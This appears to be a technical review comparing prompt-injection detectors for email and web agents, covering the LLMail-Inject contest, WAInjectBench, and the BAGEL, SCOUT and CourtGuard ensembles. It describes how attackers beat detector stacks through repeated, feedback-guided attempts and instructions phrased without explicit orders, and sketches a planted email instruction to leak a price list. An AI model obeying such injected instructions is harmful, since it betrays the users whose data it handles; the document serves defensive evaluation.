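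Because the detectors' errors are correlated, the stack performs much worse than multiplying their miss rates would predict. Adding the other three detectors to the judge still reduces the misses from about 150 attacks to about 50. Dropping the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker leaves the combined recall at 99.8%, so that detector adds little except computation and possibly more false alarms. For a developer who already runs the judge, the classifier adds the fewest false alarms, since it flagged none of the Enron emails, but it raises recall only from 99.4% to 99.6%.

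### Attempts and attackers

The same stack looks much weaker if one counts teams instead of emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues took the 62 teams that had attempted all four levels and calculated what share of those that tried each defence eventually beat it. The table shows the results for level 4 on GPT-4o-mini. It also shows how many submissions successful teams made before their first success, averaged over all levels and both models.

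| Defence | Teams that succeeded at level 4 | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| Full stack | 16.6% | not reported |

The result for spotlighting differs sharply from earlier tests. Hines and colleagues had reported that it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% on 1,000 synthetic documents, all containing variations of one simple attack that asked the model to reply with a single keyword. Their 2% is the share of documents whose attack worked, while the 52.9% is the share of teams that found at least one successful email.

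The stack's 99.8% recall is consistent with 16.6% of teams beating it, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, an attacker who makes *n* attempts has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once. With *q* at 0.2%, that chance is 16.6% after 91 attempts and 63% after 500.

This simple version overstates the attacker's chances because most submissions never made the model call the sending tool. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) report in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* that 11.1% did so in the first phase. Multiplying this by the stack's miss rate gives about one success in 4,500 submissions, so a 16.6% chance of at least one success would take about 820 attempts. Even if the 62 teams had made all the first-phase submissions, each would have averaged about 150 per combination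 of level, model and defence, which gives a 3% chance. The comparison is rough because teams probably spent more attempts on the harder combinations, but it suggests that persistence was only part of the explanation.

The rest presumably came from adaptation. The 99.8% is an average over emails aimed at any of the contest's defences, including many written to beat only the text classifier or spotlighting. A team attacking the stack could use the feedback to find the few emails that all the detectors missed. The stack's recall was presumably lower on emails written to beat it, but Abdelnabi and colleagues don't report that figure.

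Teams also carried what they learned from one level to the next. Successful teams needed an average of 157 attempts against the classifier at level 1 and about 50 at each later level. Against the judge, they needed an average of 677 at level 1, 225 at level 2, and more than 500 at levels 3 and 4. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few teams with thousands of attempts may have raised them considerably. Phi-3 also behaved inconsistently, and some teams had to submit the same email several times.

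The percentages of teams are based on at most 62 teams per combination, so at most ten teams beat the full stack at level 4. The best attackers did far better than average. The winner, who worked alone, solved 36 of the 40 combinations. Eight of the 40 used the full stack, so the winner must have beaten it at least four times.

Real attackers wouldn't be told after each email whether a detector had flagged it, and 500 strange emails to one employee might attract attention. But they could buy the same assistant, and the winner pointed out that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first", where they could also read the model's replies. They could then send an email that works to every company using the same product. For a widely sold assistant, the share of attackers who eventually succeed is therefore more relevant than recall per email, which is a better guide to crude, untuned attacks.

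Detectors make attacks harder even when attackers can evade them. In the first phase, the model called the sending tool in 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged but in 4% of those that none flagged. Changing an email enough to avoid detection often made it less effective on the model. Detectors also blocked about 21,400 submissions that met every other condition for success, seven times the number of successful attacks.

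### The second phase

For the second phase, Microsoft used only levels 1 and 2 and changed almost every defence. It added a blocklist of successful first-phase attacks and their paraphrases. It updated the text classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models, and had a language model study the attacks that had got past the judge and rewrite the judge's prompt. It also cleaned the incoming text and replaced full spotlighting with stricter instructions to the assistant and simple markers around the emails.

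No team beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini, but three teams beat it on Phi-3 at level 1. The leaderboard for that level lists how many teams beat each defence.

| Defence at level 1, second phase | Teams succeeding on Phi-3 | Teams succeeding on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 19 | 5 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 | 16 | 4 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 13 | 3 |
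| LLM judge | 6 | 3 |
| Full stack | 3 | 0 |

It is encouraging that no team beat the stack, but only three teams beat the judge alone on the same model, so the evidence that the stack adds protection is a difference of three teams. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't say how many teams seriously tried the stack. If 20 did, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The second phase was also shorter, and one of its top-ranked teams had only six days to compete.

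The two measures also differ for the Phi-4 version of TaskTracker. It caught 99.8% of the second-phase attacks in the replay, but 13 teams still beat it on Phi-3.

Microsoft changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which of them reduced the success rate. The blocklist may have contributed a good deal, since it prevented teams from reusing attacks that had already worked. However, its guarantee covers only paraphrases like those produced by the model Microsoft used to build it. Abdelnabi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to attackers who adapt.

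Hashmi and colleagues used the change of phase to test whether a detector trained on old attacks works on new ones. They trained a simple classifier on word patterns to predict which submissions would make the model call the sending tool. They scored it with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real and runs from 0 to 1. The classifier scored 0.527 on a random sample of the contest data held out from training, but only 0.077 when trained on the first phase and tested on the second. Part of the drop is due to Microsoft's changes to the assistant's instructions, which also affect whether an email works. Even so, the drop shows how much a random split of old data can exaggerate a detector's usefulness against new attacks.

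### Newer models and a narrow goal

Both models in the contest are now old, and the attacks succeed less often on a newer one. In the replay by Cheng and Tsao described earlier, an undefended agent built on gpt-5-mini obeyed 2.8% of the first-phase emails, ranging from 1.5% for level 1 to 7.1% for level 3. Cheng and Tsao call the replayed emails successes, but the first phase had only 3,018 complete successes. Most of the replayed emails must therefore have made the old model call the tool without meeting all the other conditions, such as avoiding detection.

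The low rate may be partly due to the surrounding software, because Cheng and Tsao's agent ran on a different platform and had more tools than the contest's assistant. The attackers had also tuned their emails to Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini and couldn't revise them for the replay, so a developer can't assume that switching to a newer model will stop attackers who adapt. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5-mini.

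Every attacker in the contest also had the same narrow goal of getting one message sent to one address. This may have made the attacks easier to recognise than a mixture of thefts, deletions and false statements. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore advise against training detectors directly on the dataset. Hashmi and colleagues found another problem when they trained a classifier on the contest emails and a second collection of attacks. The classifier flagged 65% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. After they added similar harmless texts to the training data, it flagged 0.6% of them.

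The contest also gave the assistant an email-sending tool it didn't need, since the user asked only for a summary or an answer at every level. Only a written instruction forbade its use. A deterministic check that withheld the tool from such requests would have stopped every attack in the contest. Detectors matter more when the user does want a message sent, which LLMail-Inject did not test.

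## WAInjectBench: flagging on any vote or on a majority

In LLMail-Inject's full stack, a flag from any one detector was enough to stop an email. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this any-vote rule with a majority vote on the same detectors and samples. The benchmark, which is for web agents like the one in Chrome, contains 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. Five detectors judge the text and five others judge the images. Several use models that newer ones have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Mistral-7B.

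The malicious samples come from six published attacks. In five, text reaches the agent through comments, pop-ups, emails, form fields or captions a model writes for altered product photos. The sixth changes a page's pixels in ways people can't see, so it appears only among the images. The harmless samples come from similar places. Each text sample is a segment (one comment, email, caption or piece of interface text) rather than a whole page.

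Two people examined the malicious segments and agreed that 601 of them contained an explicit instruction. The other 390 influence the agent without giving an order, for example by stating a false price.

### How the text detectors reach a verdict

Known-answer detection is the code-word test introduced earlier. In the version described in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), the software picks seven random characters as a key. It tells a detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, then appends the text under test. If *s* is that instruction, *x* the text, *g* the detection model and *k* the key, the software flags *x* when

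*k* ∉ *g*(*s* + *x*),

that is, when the key is missing from the reply. A text that would fool the agent but doesn't distract the detection model gets through. With Mistral-7B as the detection model, this method caught none of the 991 malicious segments.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) kept the rule but trained the detection model to be easier to redirect, because each redirection reveals an injection. Training alternates between two steps. One step optimises injected text so that the detection model still returns the key while a second model carries out the injected task. The other adjusts the detection model so that it fails to return the key on those texts but still returns it on clean ones. In its developers' tests on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections from any type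 of attack, but on WAInjectBench it caught 18.2% of injections.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose LLM to judge whether a text contains an injection. If the model finds one, it also copies out the injected passage, and the software deletes that passage so that the agent can continue. With GPT-4o as the judge, PromptArmor missed 0.23% of injected tool results on AgentDojo and flagged 0.07% of clean ones. With the same model, it caught only 27.7% of the malicious segments in WAInjectBench.

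The attacks probably explain much of this gap, since the four AgentDojo templates in the earlier test are all obvious injections. The prompts also differed. Shi and colleagues expect the judge to recognise less obvious injections by comparing them with the user's task, but in WAInjectBench the judge sees only the segment. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that rewording a judge's prompt can change its recall several-fold, so the 27.7% reflects this particular prompt more than the method.

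PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta that labels text as benign or malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped a separate label for text that a model might follow unintentionally because the category was too broad to be useful. In Meta's test on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, the classifier caught 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 9.3% of the segments in WAInjectBench.

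The fifth text detector converts each segment into a list of numbers and applies a simple classifier trained on 1,000 examples of general injections and clean text. It caught no malicious segments, and a lower threshold would hardly have helped, because it scored a malicious segment above a harmless one only 52% of the time.

### The two rules compared

The best single detector for text was PromptArmor. For images it was GPT-4o, prompted to say whether a picture contained an injection.

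| Rule | Malicious text caught | Harmless text flagged | Malicious images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Any vote | 30.8% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Majority vote | 5.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

For text, the any-vote rule caught 31 more attacks than PromptArmor alone, but false alarms rose from 3 to 46. If one segment in 1,000 were malicious, about 20% of PromptArmor's alarms would be real, compared with less than 2% of the any-vote rule's. Because the 20% estimate rests on only three false alarms, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

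Converting the published rates back into counts shows what each detector contributed to the ensemble. DataSentinel caused 29 of the 46 false alarms and caught only eight attacks that the others missed. PromptArmor and PromptGuard alone would have caught 297 of the ensemble's 305 attacks, with 14 false alarms. A developer who wants an any-vote ensemble should therefore check what each detector adds to the others, since one with respectable recall can still add little except false alarms.

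For images, the any-vote rule caught 235 more attacks than GPT-4o alone and raised 129 more false alarms. Most of the extra false alarms came from a version of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B that Liu and colleagues had trained as a detector. The rest came mainly from JailGuard, which alters copies of an image and flags it if a model's descriptions of them differ too much. The ensemble flagged only 12.8% of screenshots from the pixel attack, which makes invisible changes, but 16.8% of harmless screenshots, so a flagged screenshot was less likely to contain that attack than an unflagged one.

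Under the any-vote rule, false positives can increase faster than separate tests of the members suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards against jailbreaks around an older open model. They estimated from the members' separate results that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

### Why the majority caught so little

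A majority vote requires three of the five detectors to flag an input. Known-answer detection and the fifth classifier never flagged an attack, so the vote caught an attack only when PromptArmor, PromptGuard and DataSentinel all flagged it.

| Malicious text | PromptArmor | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | Any vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form fields with explicit instructions (62 segments) | 92% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
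| Web page text from the VPI attack (114 segments) | 96% | 0% | 86% | 98% | 0% |

On the form fields, the majority rule in effect flagged an attack only when all three good detectors did, so it caught slightly fewer than any of them alone. On the page text, PromptArmor and DataSentinel each caught most of the attacks, but PromptGuard caught none, so the majority rule caught none either.

Removing the two detectors that caught nothing would leave a panel of three, with two votes needed for a majority. Based on these counts, that panel would have caught 183 attacks (18.5%), three times as many as the panel of five, including 95 of the 114 in the second row. It would still have raised no false alarms, because no two detectors flagged the same harmless segment. PromptArmor alone caught 274 attacks with three false alarms, so even the smaller panel would have missed 91 more attacks than PromptArmor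 while avoiding only three false alarms.

The earlier calculation, in which a majority vote beat a single detector, assumed that every member caught 80% of attacks and that their errors were independent. For a majority vote to work in practice, more than half the members must usually catch the particular kind of attack, and they must not all miss the same examples. A good average isn't enough, because a detector that cannot recognise malicious forum posts votes "harmless" on every one. Of 84 screenshots of malicious forum and code-project posts, GPT-4o caught 78 and the trained LLaVA detector caught 48, but the majority rule caught two because the other three image detectors caught almost none.

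The zero false-positive rates are also uncertain because they come from samples of 2,707 texts and 948 images. The true rates could be as high as about 0.1% for texts and 0.3% for images.

### From one segment to a whole page

An agent reads many segments on a page, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it could stop using a site if any of them raises an alarm. Their harmless comments and project reports came from 120 pages with an average of 6.7 segments each. The any-vote ensemble flagged 2.48% of these segments. If false alarms were independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one would be

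1 − (1 − 0.0248)⁶·⁷ = 0.155, or 15.5%.

An agent that opened five such pages would then get a false alarm 57% of the time. With PromptArmor alone, the rate per page would be 1.7%. Detectors that accept only short inputs have the same problem with long texts. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting texts over 512 tokens and scanning each part, which gives the classifier several chances to make a mistake.

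The 15.5% estimate can't be far too low, because the 2.48% corresponds to 20 segments, which could be on at most 20 of the 120 pages, or 17%. If several were on the same page, the true figure would be lower. In the study of fifteen detectors described earlier, Liu measured this build-up directly on AgentDojo, where harmless tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, a 2024 classifier, flagged 30.1% of the outputs, and 69.1% of the tasks contained at least one flagged output, close to the 71% the formula predicts. For PIGuard the formula also predicts about 71%, but the measured figure reported earlier was 59.8%, so assuming independence can overstate the share of tasks with a flagged output.

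*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms on whole pages with much newer models. It used 9,175 pairs of test pages. The two pages in each pair were identical except that one contained an injection, usually one found on a real website. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the harmless pages, depending on page format, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.8% to 4.8%. The reported accuracies imply that Astra caught about 96% of the attacks and Opus about 78%. Better models have raised recall a great deal, but a judge that reads every page can still interrupt a lot of harmless browsing.

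An any-vote rule can also combine one model's verdicts on several versions of a page. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B judged each page's HTML code, plain text and accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use). Flagging a page if any of the three looked malicious raised recall from 73.7% to 87.7%. Chen and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate for this combination, but it can't be below 35%, the rate for the accessibility tree alone.

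### Attacks without explicit instructions

The any-vote ensemble caught 48% of the malicious text segments that contained an explicit instruction and 4% of those that did not. The 4% consisted of 17 image captions, which only PromptGuard flagged. The ensemble caught none of the 186 form fields that misled the agent without giving an order.

The text detectors together caught only 3 of the 216 pop-ups, even though every pop-up contained an explicit instruction. Liu and colleagues think the surrounding text obscured it. GPT-4o recognised 75% of the same pop-ups in screenshots, so a text detector and an image detector may complement each other better than two text detectors.

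Some of these attacks may be undetectable without the rest of the page. A field asking for an address is normal on a checkout page, but suspicious if the page already has an address field. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, tested this on mostly the same attacks. GPT-4o judged suspicious segments either alone or together with the page around them. With the page included, it missed 1% of altered forms instead of 50%, and its false-positive rate fell from 55% to 1%. These gains may not carry over to new attacks, because the prompt included checks designed for these types of segment. The false-positive rates also come from only 76 clean pages.

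More context doesn't help every detector. DataSentinel flagged about 1% of the harmless segments in WAInjectBench when it was given them separately, but when Wang and colleagues gave it the text of whole pages, it flagged at least 95% of the harmless pages in four of five groups.

Training on web attacks also helped only narrowly. Liu and colleagues trained the simple text classifier on half of the malicious forum and code-project posts. It caught 90% of the other half but none of the other attacks, presumably because it had learned how those posts were written.

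Liu and colleagues then rewrote the 84 malicious posts by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping their purpose. PromptArmor's recall fell from 70.2% (59 posts) to 35.7% (30 posts). They don't report whether the rewritten posts still redirected an agent, so some may have been harmless as well as harder to detect. In the main results, PromptArmor had caught only 60.7% of the original posts. They don't explain this difference, but variation of that size couldn't account for the whole fall.

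Several of the other results also rest on few samples. The measured recall of 60.7% on the 84 posts is consistent with a true value between about 50% and 71%, and the benchmark has only 31 malicious emails and messages. The overall averages give more weight to attacks with more samples. PromptArmor caught only two of the 606 segments in three large groups (pop-ups, captions without explicit instructions, and form fields without explicit instructions). Its recall would be 43% instead of 27.7% if all eight groups of malicious text counted equally.

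Chen and colleagues note that the benchmark's malicious and harmless samples are not paired, so detectors may partly be responding to differences in topic or style. Liu and colleagues checked this for captions by generating new harmless captions with the same model that wrote the malicious ones, and no detector flagged any of the new captions. Liu and colleagues did not optimise any attack against the detectors, so the detection rates are probably upper bounds.

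## BAGEL, SCOUT and CourtGuard: alternatives to a fixed vote

In WAInjectBench, the majority vote failed because detectors that couldn't recognise an attack counted as much as those that could. BAGEL and SCOUT try to avoid this with routing, in which an extra component chooses which detectors to run on each input. CourtGuard uses debate, in which two language models argue opposite sides and a third decides.

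To compare them, suppose an assistant receives a supplier's email containing a long quoted thread. In the thread, an attacker has planted an instruction to send the company's price list to an outside address.

### BAGEL: small specialists

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe BAGEL in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*. They trained nine copies of Meta's 86-million-parameter PromptGuard 2, each on a different public dataset. The datasets hold 408,556 prompts in total. Six include jailbreaks, five include openly harmful requests, and only three include prompt injections. They set each copy's threshold to maximise F1 on a tenth of its dataset.

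BAGEL runs some of the nine classifiers on each prompt and combines their predictions into one verdict. The simplest version picks five at random, with 430 million parameters in total. If only one of the nine can recognise the instruction in the supplier's email, a random five will include that classifier 56% of the time, and the other four may still outweigh it. A router improves these odds by choosing the classifier that seems to suit the prompt best, and BAGEL draws the rest at random. The router was a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) in the February 2026 version and is DistilBERT, a small language model, in the October 2026 revision. Because of PromptGuard's 512-token limit, the classifiers could miss an instruction deep in the thread unless the developer splits the email.

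In the February version, BAGEL missed 9.5% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.922. The October figures are much worse. They come from 5,340 prompts in five datasets that Hassan and colleagues had not used for training or setting thresholds, and this harder test probably explains most of the drop. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts let through.

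| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five classifiers at random | 34.2% | 30.7% | 0.757 | 0.675 |
| BAGEL, router and three classifiers | 32.5% | 28.8% | 0.772 | 0.694 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 43.1% | 6.8% | 0.717 | 0.751 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 52.8% | 8.9% | 0.631 | 0.692 |
| StruQ (7 billion parameters) | 6.5% | 73.2% | 0.880 | 0.602 |
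| Flagging everything | 0% | 100% | 0.886 | 0.500 |

F1 is a poor measure here because 79% of the test prompts are attacks. As Hassan and colleagues point out, a detector that flagged every prompt would have a higher F1 than BAGEL. ShieldGemma would do better than BAGEL on ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, because its true-positive rate is 8.4 times its false-positive rate, compared with 2.3 times for BAGEL with the router.

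Hassan and colleagues reply that at least 19% of the harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, and that a developer could raise the thresholds. The imitations explain only some of the false positives. Even if BAGEL with the router had flagged all 210 of them, it would also have flagged about 12% of the other harmless prompts. Raising the thresholds is a reasonable suggestion, but they don't report how many attacks BAGEL would catch at a lower false-positive rate.

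The router helps most when few classifiers run. With one classifier, F1 is 0.747 if the router picks it and 0.710 if the choice is random. With all nine, the router makes no difference and F1 is 0.764. The router's best F1, 0.772 with three classifiers, is only slightly higher, so its main benefit is that fewer classifiers need to run.

When a new kind of attack appears, a developer can train one more small classifier without changing the others. Hassan and colleagues tested this by training a tenth classifier on part of WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, then retraining the router and testing on another part. With a single routed classifier, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The test contained 2,000 attacks and 210 harmless prompts, so these scores imply that the share of attacks caught rose from 54–60% to 85–94%. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.95, so F1 on this test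 barely reflects false alarms.

### SCOUT: predicting which detectors will be right

*Send a SCOUT First*, by SCOUT's developers Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), maps the errors of different detectors on 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts, placing similar texts close together. A keyword scanner and several simple classifiers missed attacks in long structured texts, such as web pages and emails with quoted threads. Attention Tracker, which measures how a model divides its attention between the user's goal and the document, raised false alarms in many areas of the map and flagged 70% of the harmless texts. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, made fewer and more scattered errors, but it missed 9 of the 42 attacks that misused tools. A small DeBERTa classifier caught all 42.

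SCOUT tries to exploit these differences. It would handle the supplier's email as follows.

1. Beforehand, each detector has run once on 400 labelled examples, and SCOUT has recorded whether it was right and how long it took.
2. SCOUT finds the ten examples most similar to the email in structure, whatever their topic.
3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained for this purpose, reads the email and the detectors' records on the five closest examples. It predicts whether each detector will be right about the email and how long it will take.
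4. SCOUT runs the fast detectors that the model expects to be right and takes a weighted vote. If there are none, GPT-4o decides.
5. If the vote is decisive, it stands. If not, GPT-4o decides, unless the model expects GPT-4o to be wrong, in which case the vote stands anyway.

A detector's weight is *w* = 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, where *a* is its share of correct answers on the ten similar examples and *b* is its share of correct answers on all 400. The vote is the total weight of the detectors that flag the email divided by the total weight of those that ran. Suppose SCOUT selects two detectors, and the first got eight of the ten similar examples and 70% of all examples right, so its weight is 0.76. The second got five of the ten and 65% of all examples right, so its weight is 0.56. If only the first flags the email, the vote is 0.76 / 1.32 = 0.58.

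The recommended setting requires at least 87.5% of the weight to be on one side, so the email goes to GPT-4o. This is close to a unanimity rule, since six of seven equally weighted detectors would make up only 85.7% of the weight.

The table compares SCOUT with fixed arrangements on the same 450 texts. The two cascades also send uncertain cases to GPT-4o. One lets every fast detector vote, and the other gives detectors equal weight.

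| Arrangement | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 93.3% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |
| GPT-4o on every text | 92.4% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Cascade without the predictor | 92.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| Cascade with equal weights | 92.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 516 s |
| Majority vote of fast detectors | 73.6% | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |

SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as GPT-4o and took 40% less time, but it raised 14 false alarms against GPT-4o's four. Their totals differed by only four correct answers out of 450. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of SCOUT's alarms would be real, compared with about 4% of GPT-4o's. Comparing SCOUT with the cascade that lacks a predictor is more informative about routing. With the predictor, the cascade caught seven more attacks, raised one more false alarm and took 15% less time.

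These small gains may be slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the vote threshold and the weighting using results on the same 450 texts. They then kept those settings for three outside benchmarks of 1,000 texts each, which are a fairer test. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, web pages and other content, SCOUT with GPT-4o as the judge was 97.1% accurate, compared with 89.4% for GPT-4o alone. On the second benchmark, IPI, SCOUT scored 90.1% and GPT-4o 90.3%. On the third, IHEval, which tests conflicts between instructions of different authority, SCOUT was more accurate overall (84.4% against 80.9%) but missed 13.8% of attacks, while GPT-4o missed 0.8%. Most of the fast detectors had close to chance accuracy on IHEval.

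Several detectors had been trained on other BIPIA examples, which also contributed to the BIPIA result. The DeBERTa classifier alone reached 93.2% on that benchmark.

A single trained detector did better than SCOUT on SCOUT's home benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model of the same size to label texts directly, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark's 450 texts. But it missed between 53% and 75% of attacks on the three outside benchmarks, where the combination of detectors did much better. This is good evidence for keeping a varied set of detectors, because the single detector had learned the style of its training data.

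### CourtGuard: prosecution, defence and judge

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) calls one language model three times, as prosecution, defence and judge. For the supplier's email, the prosecution would argue that the text contains an injection, perhaps because a supplier has no reason to request a price list through an assistant. The defence would argue that it is harmless, perhaps because business emails often ask people to forward documents. The judge then reads both arguments and gives a verdict.

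Wu and Maslowski compared CourtGuard with a single judge built on the same model. They tested both on 5,000 attack emails from LLMail-Inject and on 330 harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of injections.

| Model | Attacks caught by single judge | Attacks caught by CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged by single judge | Harmless prompts flagged by CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
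| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The debate lowered the false-positive rate for two of the three models. With Llama, it avoided 13 false alarms in 330 harmless prompts but missed three quarters of the attacks that the single judge had caught. The tradeoff was better with Gemma, though CourtGuard still flagged a quarter of harmless prompts. Results with Phi improved, but CourtGuard still missed three quarters of the attacks. On a separate set of jailbreaks, CourtGuard caught fewer than the single judge with all three models, although Wu and Maslowski's tables give conflicting figures for how many fewer.

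Wu and Maslowski think the single judge tends to assume guilt or innocence before it reasons, while the court has to consider both possibilities. Another likely factor is that the defence model must argue for harmlessness even when there is no good case for it, and a small judge model may not be able to tell a weak argument from a strong one. Wu and Maslowski also adjusted their prompts using only Gemma and 19 examples, so better prompts might help the other models.

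These models were small, and debate may work better with others. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an unrelated system of the same name that also uses debate, to screen for unsafe content. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, one round of debate caught 90% of unsafe items, against 81% for a single judge, while the false-positive rate rose from 8.3% to 9.0%. Some of this gain may have come from formatting, because the single judge gave no valid answer for 58 of the 1,785 items, while the debate gave one for every item.

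### When routing helps

Routing can improve accuracy only if the detectors fail on different inputs. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. One detector catches 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Either detector alone catches 60% of attacks. If a router picks the right specialist with probability *r*, the pair catches 0.3 + 0.6*r*, which is 84% when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 0.5, the router is choosing at random and the pair catches 60%, the same as either detector alone. If both detectors caught 60% of each kind, choosing between them by kind of attack would not improve on that rate.

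If the detectors' errors were independent, an any-vote rule would catch 93% of these attacks, more than a perfect router could. But if each detector had a false-positive rate of 5%, the any-vote rule would flag 9.75% of harmless texts and the router only 5%. Routing is therefore mainly a way to use specialists without adding up all their false alarms, and it also avoids running them all.

Real routers are far from perfect. SCOUT's has some ability to predict when its fast detectors will fail, but almost no ability to predict when its judge, GPT-4o, will. Its predictions about whether a fast detector would be right were 74% accurate, compared with 68% for a simple rule that copied the majority outcome on similar examples. Its predictions about GPT-4o were 92.7% accurate, but GPT-4o was right on 92.4% of the texts, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate.

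*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system of specialist models can depend on its router. The paper's system, RouteGuard, sends conversations to any of five specialists, each trained on one area such as cybersecurity or agent safety. It sorted safe from unsafe conversations with 89.2% accuracy, the same as the best single model trained on all the data. When Mo and colleagues kept the specialists but replaced the router with each of four simpler ones, accuracy fell to between 71% and 80%. RouteGuard was more accurate than the best single model on data from unfamiliar sources, at up to 87.1% against 84.8%. But its router can classify a conversation as safe without consulting any specialist, and if that is wrong, no later step can correct it.

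*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined a related problem, routers that choose which model answers a request. On test requests from unfamiliar categories, the router did worse than the fixed model that scored best on those same requests. It did slightly better on average than a fixed model chosen beforehand, as a developer would have to choose it, though much of the time it was sending every request to that same model. A developer considering SCOUT should likewise choose the best single detector on one set of data and compare it with the router on another.

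Adding detectors doesn't necessarily improve a router either. When Zhang and colleagues added two detectors to SCOUT, its false-positive rate fell from 7.2% to 5.1%, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 6.3% to 10.2%. Routing also can't help if all the detectors are unsuitable. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that none of the injection detectors it tested could support automatic blocking at a low false-positive rate.

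### Cost and latency

An ensemble that runs its detectors in parallel takes as long as the slowest one, but the developer pays for all of them. BAGEL is fast and inexpensive to run. Each classifier needs about 1 GB of memory, so the routed version needs a little over 3 GB while running, though all nine classifiers take up 9.4 GB of storage. CourtGuard makes three calls instead of one, and the judge's call can't start until both arguments are finished. Wu and Maslowski report that a language model running on a local computer can take several seconds to classify a prompt.

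SCOUT averaged 0.88 seconds per text, against 1.46 for GPT-4o alone. The predictor and the fast detectors together take less than a tenth of a second, so SCOUT saves time if it skips GPT-4o on more than about 6% of texts, and in the test it skipped GPT-4o on 43%. The saving would probably be smaller in normal use, because most real traffic is harmless and SCOUT skipped GPT-4o on only 37% of harmless texts, compared with 47% of attacks.

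The fast detectors also caused 13 of SCOUT's 14 false alarms, wrongly flagging 18% of the 73 harmless texts they settled without GPT-4o. A developer could have GPT-4o check all their alarms. On harmless traffic, this would increase the share of texts that GPT-4o reads from 63% to 69% and remove most of the false alarms. But GPT-4o would also clear some attacks that only the fast detectors recognise, including some of the tool misuse it tends to miss.

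Adding judges takes more model calls for little or no gain in accuracy. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested judges on 929 prompts, with the harmless ones taken from Singapore's public service chatbots. They averaged the judges' scores using the fixed weights and threshold that gave the best F1. Some pairs did slightly better than a single judge, but performance often fell as they added more. Singapore's chatbots use one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which caught 87% of the attacks in about 1.5 seconds per prompt. Its published precision implies that it flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. PromptGuard took 0.04 seconds but caught only 16% of the attacks.

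### Attackers who adapt

None of the three systems has been tested against attackers who adapt to its router or its debate. Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL on fixed public datasets and assumed attackers who type prompts into a chat window, so its results are weak evidence about instructions hidden in emails. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't test attackers who target SCOUT's router, and Wu and Maslowski say they didn't test adaptive attacks on CourtGuard. People had adapted the LLMail-Inject emails to other defences, but nobody revised them to get past CourtGuard's judge.

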